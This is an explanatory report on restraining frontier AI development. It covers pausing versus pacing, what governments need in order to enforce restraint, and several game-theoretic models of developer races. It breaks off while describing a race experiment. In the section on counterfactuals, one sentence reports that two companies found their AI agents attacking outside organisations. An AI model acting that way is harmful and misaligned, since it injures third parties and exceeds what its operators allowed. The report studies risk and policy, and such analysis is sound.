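# Can governments and corporations restrain AI development for social benefit?

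## What it means to restrain AI, and who could do it

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the few companies that build them. Since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued over whether anyone should or could restrain this technology. In this debate, restraint means choosing to develop or release a technology more slowly, less widely or under stricter conditions than incentives favour.

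Suppose a company thinks its next model needs six more weeks of safety work, and its rivals are a few months behind. Something similar happened in late 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a large amount of data. What would make a company wait, and what could make all of them do so?

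A company that is ahead of its competitors can delay development on its own and stay ahead, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead". A company with a three-month lead, for example, could wait six weeks and still be in front. But leads are short when every company is developing as fast as it can. A company that waits longer than its lead has in effect dropped out of the race, and the danger it worried about then comes from the companies still in it. Most proposals therefore aim for collective restraint, in which several developers slow down because they have agreed to or because a government makes them.

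### Training or use, pausing or pacing

Limits on AI can apply to development, the training of more capable models, or to deployment, meaning who may use a model and for what. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) argues that public debate conflates the two. Rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis apply within a country's borders, and he considers them feasible and already under way. Frontier training is global, and he argues that no single jurisdiction can control which capabilities exist. The success of a law on AI in hiring is therefore poor evidence that a limit on training would work.

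Governments can restrict deployment quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order covered access to existing models and did not limit what Anthropic could train next.

The distinction is less clear inside the companies, because they use their own unreleased models to build the next ones. If that happens with less and less human involvement, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and a rule about public release does nothing to slow it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes holding a finished model back for testing from slowing AI down, because capabilities keep growing while the model is withheld.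 Limits on the computing power a company may use, or on its use of AI to automate research, can affect that growth.

Restraint also varies in degree. A pause completely stops some activity, such as training a class of models, for a stated time or until a condition is met. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) could now greatly reduce the risk. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop powerful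 AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes the reverse order. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resume only if China is determined to race regardless. Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei speaks of a year or two and Lifland of many years, which is far longer than any American lead would cover. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei's position is also ambiguous about whether he would want a pause if every relevant party joined it. Objecting that a pause is infeasible is different from objecting that it is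 undesirable, and an agreement with China would address only some of the reasons behind these objections.

Actual proposals often mix the two. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested that developers could keep working up to certain limits, but that none should cross them until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but that he gave neither a level nor a date. Carlsmith also expects something like a series of checkpoints to work better than one long pause, partly because it would be harder to get anyone to adopt a regime with no route to approval.

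### What a government needs

To make every developer wait, a government needs political will, meaning that those in power must want restraint enough to accept its drawbacks. It also needs governance capacity, which is the ability to find out what developers are doing, decide what to do about it and enforce that decision. This requires information, legal authority, staff and sanctions. Finally, the government needs something physical or legal to act on.

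Carlsmith calls widespread political will the first and most central bottleneck, though he thinks it could shift fast once AI visibly changes people's lives. Capacity is slower to develop. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI will take years to build, so a government that waits for dangerous systems to arrive will have started too late. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. They did not ask the government to slow the research.

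The obvious targets for restraint are compute, the computing power used to train and run models, and, on the legal side, the companies that build them. In practice, compute means specialised chips in data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed regulating the large firms that build frontier models, as American law already does with banks and insurers, because rules written for particular models quickly become outdated. How much control either target would provide is disputed. Koonin points out that anyone can copy a model's files in seconds, and that from outside a data centre, training a dangerous system looks the same as forecasting the weather. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more optimistic about verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. It finds that many international agreements appear verifiable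 without speculative technology, some with existing hardware.

Failure at any one of these points is enough to defeat restraint. For example, once a developer publishes the learned parameters of an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it, and even a determined and well-staffed agency cannot recall the copies. According to Koonin, an executive order that President Trump issued in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which companies share models with federal evaluators, and expressly ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. The evaluators may learn a lot, but the order gives them no power to make a company wait.

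### The actors and what pushes them

Anthropic and OpenAI lead AI development, with Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI behind them. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax trail the Americans by roughly six to twelve months. They stay this close partly by learning from the leaders' models, methods and published results. Both groups depend on a narrow supply of chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the leading ones, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. In the US, the president and his departments, Congress, and the states share power over AI, and states such as California and New York have passed their own laws. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds companies that sell there, although the leading developers are based elsewhere. The Chinese government decides what its own companies may do, and any international agreement would achieve little without it.

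Commercial pressure affects the companies most directly. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the split could put the two on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so on November 19 and raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's value at $2 trillion on the first day of trading and around $1.3 trillion soon after. When that much money depends on expected growth, a delay of even a few weeks is expensive.

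Competition can also push companies towards caution, and Amodei's strategy depends on this. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that after a few such messages those companies take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz accepts that the effect exists but thinks the harm outweighs it, because Anthropic's position at the front of the field also induces others to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

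The second pressure comes from national security. Trump has rejected calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb the country's AI development (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Koonin considers this pressure worse than the one that has weakened climate agreements. Cheating on emissions gains a country money, but cheating on an AI agreement may also give it an advantage in intelligence, cyber operations and weapons. The two pressures also reinforce each other, since a company that wants no new rules can always say that rules would help China.

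### Two games

In what researchers call race dynamics, each developer or state gives up caution for speed because it expects its rivals to do the same. Researchers usually analyse this with a small table of payoffs, and the conclusions depend heavily on which table fits the situation.

Carlsmith offers some figures for a race between two countries to build superintelligence. A country thinks there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds the system alone, and a 60 percent chance if its rival gets there first. The risk is lower if both go slowly. Turning these risks into payoffs also requires putting a value on the futures in which people survive. For illustration, suppose each country values a world order it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that each country assigns the 50 percent risk to its own project and the 60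 percent risk to its rival's, and that they are equally likely to finish first if both race.

Suppose going slowly helps only a little and leaves a 40 percent risk. Mutual caution is then worth 60 percent of 70 to each country, or 42. A country that races alone gets 50, the one it beats gets 16, and if both race each can expect the average of those two, 33. This is a prisoner's dilemma (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

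| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 42, 42 | 16, 50 |
| A races | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (50 rather than 42) or races (33 rather than 16). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 33, though both would have preferred the 42 they would get if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

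Now put in Carlsmith's own figure for the risk when both go slowly, 10 percent. Mutual caution becomes worth 63, and nothing else changes:

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| A races | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

If B goes slowly, A should too, since its payoff is then 63 rather than 50. If B races, A should race. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both go slowly and one in which both race. It is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone.

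With these values, the game changes from one to the other when the risk under mutual caution is about 29 percent. Above roughly 53 percent there is no dilemma, because both countries prefer racing together to waiting together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which racing together also pays better in a single round, where two reckless players earn 2 each and two careful ones earn 1 each. Over the whole race, mutual caution pays better only once the risk of disaster built up by reckless play passes about 13 percent.

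The difference matters for policy. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) says that players defect out of fear in a stag hunt, but out of both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma. Good evidence that the other side is waiting addresses fear, while countering greed requires a penalty or some other change to the payoffs. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, because a country that announces its rival will never slow down gives that rival a reason to keep going.

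Researchers disagree about which game describes AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems handle such conflicts, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma model to those who favour racing to artificial general intelligence, and disputes it. It argues that racing raises the risks, makes the opponent more likely to race too, and may win less than its supporters expect. Carlsmith adds the possibility that a government could fit neither game because it thinks loss of control is a fantasy. Players act on the risk they believe in, so that government would race whatever its rival did, and would not sign an agreement to slow down even if everyone else would.

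### What counts as a social benefit

The payoffs above cover only extinction and power, but most people who want AI restrained have more concerns than these. Koonin mentions job losses, biased algorithms, faked media and surveillance, and observes that people in the US overwhelmingly object to how companies and agencies use AI, and seldom to the country staying at the frontier. Consumer protection and help for displaced workers therefore mostly concern deployment. Companies could keep replacing workers with today's models during a pause in training, and a strict law on AI in hiring would do little about a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

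Any case for delaying AI should also count the benefits lost in the meantime. Koonin lists better cancer diagnostics, faster drug development and higher farm yields among the things a country would forgo. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. To weigh such losses against the risks, Carlsmith notes that about 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year and estimates the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Carlsmith discusses, counts only the interests of people now alive and supports a delay of a few years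 at most.

That sum assumes restraint that works perfectly and has no side effects. Carlsmith's main worries about restraint in practice are that an international regime would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and that a badly designed one would give authoritarian states an advantage. Either could leave the public worse off even if AI became safer.

### What would have happened otherwise

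Every kind of evidence on this question is limited because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restraint. Even the cause of a given act of caution is hard to identify. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, some in the industry credited the employees' open letter, Fortune (2026) reported. But both companies had also just found their AI agents attacking outside organisations, and either the letter or this discovery might have been enough to prompt the pause.

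The effect of waiting is also hard to measure. Lifland's group estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimate comes from a model of how AI research speeds itself up, and no one can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had started on time. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they could not learn from American ones has the same weakness.

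Successful restraint is perhaps hardest of all to recognise. If a company waits and no disaster follows, the extra work it did during the delay may have removed a danger, or there may have been none. Historical cases are also hard to interpret, because the technologies that states managed to restrain may be the ones that nobody wanted very badly. If so, they are a poor guide to AI, which promises both profit and military power. A mathematical model avoids the problem because researchers can simulate the race with and without restraint, but they must assume in advance how the competitors behave.

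## Mathematical models of competition between developers

Formal models of the AI race lead to conflicting recommendations on some practical matters, including whether rivals should see each other's progress. Most of the conflicts come from different assumptions about what the competitors want, what they know and when they can act.

### A single choice of safety level

Much of the literature builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. It then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its project succeeds with probability s and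 ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, differences in capability between teams usually exceed anything a team could gain by cutting precautions.

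Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is εse/μ. It also has an expected loss of ε/n from the added danger in cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en).

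If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Less capable teams thus take fewer precautions. If all the teams' capabilities are public, the leader only has to watch the runner-up, which trails it by a gap Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and this stops being worth the risk once the leader has lowered its own level to Δ/e. A leader with a close rival and high enmity therefore takes almost no precautions.

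Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the risk of disaster, with k short for en − e + 1:

| What teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en, otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/[(n+1)k] if μ < k, otherwise kⁿ/[(n+1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/[e(n+1)] if μ < e, otherwise the same plus (μ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n+1)μⁿ] |

For μ = 2, these formulas give the following risks:

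| | Teams know nothing | Own capability | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger in this model, as one would expect. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know each other's capabilities. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only when it is weak, which means that every other team was weak too. If they know everyone's, the winner is dangerous whenever the runner-up is close, which is much more common.

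There are exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk because they are less likely to all be weak. When enmity is low and μ is small, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. For example, with two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42 percent with full knowledge and 56 percent with private knowledge. Complete ignorance is never worse than either. In 2013 the three thought teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now publish scores on common tests, so the right-hand column probably describes today's situation better.

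### Imitation over many rounds

In that model a team acts once and cannot respond to what the others do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a race of many rounds. Players from a large population meet in pairs. Each round brings a small market benefit, and whoever completes the last round first takes a much larger prize. A safe player pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player skips them and moves at a higher speed v, but may lose everything in a setback. The probability of this is p for a player that never takes precautions. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe player, which then loses that round's benefit. Some players are always safe, some never are, and some begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Players tend to imitate whoever is doing well rather than calculate a best strategy, and the model tracks which behaviour spreads.

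When the prize is near and outweighs everything else, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability of losing the prize through unsafe play. Two unsafe players finish v times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn v times as much per round if they keep the prize, and v(1 − p) times as much on average. Everyone does better under safe play if v(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/v. Safe play may still fail to spread above this threshold, because a safe player who meets an unsafe one gets none of the prize. If players are equally likely to meet safe and unsafe opponents, safe play has the advantage only if p > 1 − 1/(3v).

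If skipping precautions makes development 50 percent faster, the cutoffs are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, safe play spreads on its own, so regulation is unnecessary. Between the two, unsafe play takes over even though all players would be better off playing safe, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, unsafe play also takes over, but a regulator who forced players to be safe would leave them worse off.

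When the prize is a long way off and players depend on the benefits of each round, however, safe play tends to dominate. Over a middle range of risks, players are even more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should inspect less in that range. In the short race, the range of conditions where regulation helps grows with the number of competitors, because it takes only one reckless player to beat the cautious ones.

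These results measure harm only by the developers' average payoff and leave out the public. If a setback also hurt bystanders, society would prefer safe play at lower levels of risk than developers do, so the case for regulation would extend below the 33 percent line. The finding that regulation can backfire is therefore best read as a warning that it can reduce developers' payoffs when the risks are small.

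*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the same game on networks, where each player competes only with its neighbours. The results changed little when everyone had the same number of neighbours. When a few players had very many connections, unsafe play became rarer under almost all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could steer a whole population by influencing a well-connected minority. Their simulations had between 100 and 1,024 players, though, so the result may apply better to the many firms that build products on AI than to the few at the frontier.

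### Pacing against a moving threshold

Amodei's call for pacing prompted Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which models when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety research and institutions set a threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle, which rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster has a positive hazard rate, meaning a chance per unit of time given that it has not happened yet. This rate either stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because the model that exceeds the threshold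 remains in use until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Before that, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB) per unit of time. Its profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both gain when both advance. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β for the discounted total to be finite.

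Now compare two ways of playing, starting with both firms on the threshold. If they pace together at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. The value of this, as a multiple of current profit, is

P = 1/[r − g(α − β)]

If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but disaster may end them:

R = 1/[r − (α − β) + h]

Here h is the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make a race worth what it is actually worth. Pacing together beats racing together when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, since its rival's progress goes on eating into its profits. These two amounts are the cutoffs between three regimes:

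| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is stable and permanent joint pacing is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable and permanent racing is not |

More danger thus makes cooperation easier. In the lowest-danger regime, both firms prefer to race, so they face no dilemma. The public might prefer that they didn't race, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took society's losses into account.

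The main example is in the middle regime. It has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, in arbitrary units of time and capability. The cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Joint pacing yields 1/2.5 = 0.400, and joint racing yields 1/2.9 = 0.345.

Both firms would rather pace, but the leader will slow down to let the rival catch up only if the rival would then start pacing too. Suppose the leader is on the threshold, 0.1 units of capability ahead, and drops to the speed of safety research. The rival keeps racing and draws level after 0.2 units of time. If it then races on, the leader has to start racing again too, having gained a short period of safety and lost its lead. Slowing down is then worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have got by racing throughout. If the rival would instead start pacing once it had caught up, the same slowdown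 would be worth 0.370.

Pacing is stable for a similar reason. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing sets off a race as soon as its rival notices, and its payoff falls from 0.400 to 0.345. Whether the firms expect racing or pacing, neither gains by departing from it alone, so the game is a version of the introduction's stag hunt that takes place over time.

Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms widen the range in which pacing is stable. If capabilities start far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing even under conditions that would support pacing from a better start, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be dangerous in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh also find that cooperation is not always safe, because under some conditions both firms would earn more by taking turns to push past the threshold than by pacing along it.

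### What happens when progress is hidden

All this depends on firms being able to react. Take the same numbers, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, and suppose that each firm had to choose one speed at the start and keep it forever. The formulas then give these payoffs (A's comes first in each cell):

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| A races | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

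This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, because a firm that races past a pacing rival keeps its advantage. When the rival can see this and respond, the firm can no longer get the 0.417 payoff from racing while its rival paces, which makes pacing possible.

AI companies can see only part of their rivals' progress, since each uses its best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting a firm's progress stay hidden for a fixed lag L. A firm can then race in secret for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone responds. Pacing fails below the lower cutoff whatever the lag, and can survive any lag at or above the upper cutoff. Between the two, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that still supports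 pacing is about 0.61 units of time, which would let a cheating firm get 0.3 units of capability ahead. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an evaluator work inside the company, for example from METR, which tests frontier models.

Armstrong's model seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In that model, teams learn how capable the others are and then set their safety level once. A leader who learns that the runner-up is close can use this knowledge only to cut precautions, and no team can respond later. In the two-firm model, the firms learn about each other during the race, and each can make its own restraint conditional on the other's. They also learn whether a rival has sped up rather than how close it is. Reports that a competitor is keeping to an agreed pace may well support restraint, while a public ranking of who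 is nearest the finish, with no agreement in place, could lead developers to cut precautions, as Armstrong and colleagues feared.

### A disaster that both sides share

In the models so far, a bigger danger makes players more careful, at least past some point. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this breaks down once a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is under way. Two players are each able to deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It works safely with probability π. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D, whoever caused it. The loser's share of the prize, S, is close to zero. The payoffs are:

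- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which grows with D. When V is between these two values, in what Tan calls the suicide region, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

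For example, let π be 80 percent, I = 10, D = 100 and S = 0. A player prefers going first to going second if the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but going first is better than neither player deploying only if the AGI is worth more than 37.5. At a value of 30, going first yields 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and going second yields −20, so each player rushes to deploy, even though both would get 0 if neither did. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

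Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Restraint then cannot reduce the danger, so the size of the danger makes no difference. The same is true in the two-firm pacing model when tied firms race, because the slower firm cannot lower the hazard set by the faster one. But firms in that model can also wait together, and then the size of the danger matters a great deal. Tan mentions an earlier game by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first, and replies that it describes the period before a race has begun. The disagreement is therefore about whether players who are already racing can return to expecting each other to wait, and Tan's formulas rest on the assumption that they cannot.

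Mistrust of the rival's safety work strengthens the incentive to go first. Suppose a player believes that its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent. Going first then seems to reduce the risk of disaster, which is worth another 10 with the figures above. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the AGI were worth nothing. This motive grows with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may have the most reason to hurry.

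Tan considers two remedies. Developers could post a large sum in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. The sum would have to be 2D to align their decisions with the joint interest of both players. Nobody could pay that if D represents the ruin of the world, but a smaller sum would still discourage some unsafe deployments. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize with the loser, who would need 40 percent in the example, or 49 percent if the disaster were ten times as bad.

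On this view, inspection would help for only part of the race. While the leader can see that its rival is years from success, it has time to be careful. But when the trailing developer sees that the leader is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system because it expects to lose otherwise. Sharing the prize would also weaken that motive.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

None of these models estimates how much faster companies go when they compete than they would under a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), tries to do this for three laboratories. It covers the period from when AI can do machine-learning engineering by itself to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the main figures from a scenario by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. If the laboratories go at full speed, each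 putting half its compute into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

In this model, slowing down means that researchers know more about safety when each level of capability arrives, but the world also spends more months exposed to each level. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. If safety research taught people nothing, this value would be negative and nobody should slow down, even without competitors. At the assumed rate of learning the value is positive, and laboratories slow down until it falls to what they lose from another month of delay.

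Under a common rule, one month of delay costs only the discount rate, r, set at 0.25 percent. For a laboratory in a race of N competitors the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)q

where κ is how strongly early arrival improves the odds of winning, and q is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and q = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent. It has three parts:

- Discounting adds 0.25 points, the same as under a common rule.
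- The hazard externality adds 0.5 points. Each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates.
- The contest adds 7.5 points, because arriving earlier takes chances of winning away from the others. A one-year head start multiplies the odds against a rival by 2.5.

| | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
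| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap between racing and the unlimited common rule depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but if one removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to any gain from speed. The average over both orders is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, and the externality matters more than the contest.

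One laboratory acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its research to the coordinated level, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three. More safety work also achieves much less without a speed limit. When every laboratory has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the laboratories race harder, and the risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety effort under a common rule. For this reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits, to leave the pace unchanged.

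Complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule does. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research because its results would speed up everyone. This would require far more disclosure than letting an evaluator see how fast a company is moving. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and what they publish would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model omits.

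These estimates have several limitations. Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing laboratories spend the assumed 50 percent on research, without measuring how strongly the market rewards early arrival. The contest's large share of the hurdle follows mostly from that choice, as Gan acknowledges. The method also fails if the period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because no value of κ then produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates, but not everyone would put it above 12 percent. The common rule also nearly stops capability research for almost six years, and the calculation leaves out customers' losses from waiting for better models. It also leaves out the harm that a catastrophe would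 do to people outside the industry, which would strengthen the case for the rule.

### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether developers race or pace. In the two-firm example, raising the effective hazard from 0.4 to 1.1 moves the outcome through all three regimes, and no one knows where in that range the real figure lies or how to express safety and capability on a common scale. The models show which facts matter and in which direction, but a government cannot use them to work out which regime it is in.

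Players in these models also agree about the danger, at least in broad terms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know exactly where the threshold is and how fast the hazard rises beyond it. Real developers disagree about both. If one firm in their example believed the effective hazard was 0.4 and the other believed it was 0.9, the first would prefer racing together to pacing together, and the second could not rely on the first to pace.

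Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, though they think their results might also apply to the US and China, and Tan models two states or companies. Tan expects the disaster term to drop out with more than two players also. Pacing depends more on the number of players, because the most capable developer sets the hazard for everybody, and two firms that trust each other gain little if a third keeps racing. Most models that vary the number of competitors find that adding more makes the race more dangerous.

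These models leave out almost all politics. They treat a firm as a single decision-maker with one aim, although an actual company has investors, employees and a government that may want it to hurry. Gan's common rule applies to everyone at no cost, and nobody evades it or lobbies against it. Except in the imitation models, players also choose their best strategy without error, which people in laboratory races may not do. Where racing and pacing are both stable, as in the middle regime of Fudenberg and Koh, the mathematics does not explain how firms that expect a race would come to expect anything else.

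## Experiments and war games about AI races

Researchers have used laboratory experiments and war games to study how people behave in a race. The experiments, which have simple rules and small payments, allow controlled comparisons, but the players are usually members of the public. In the war games, players act as governments or companies in an invented crisis. These games attract officials and experts, but every session goes differently, so it is hard to tell what caused the outcome.

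### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports a two-player game based on one of the imitation models. The researchers recruited players through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and paired them. Each player ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average.

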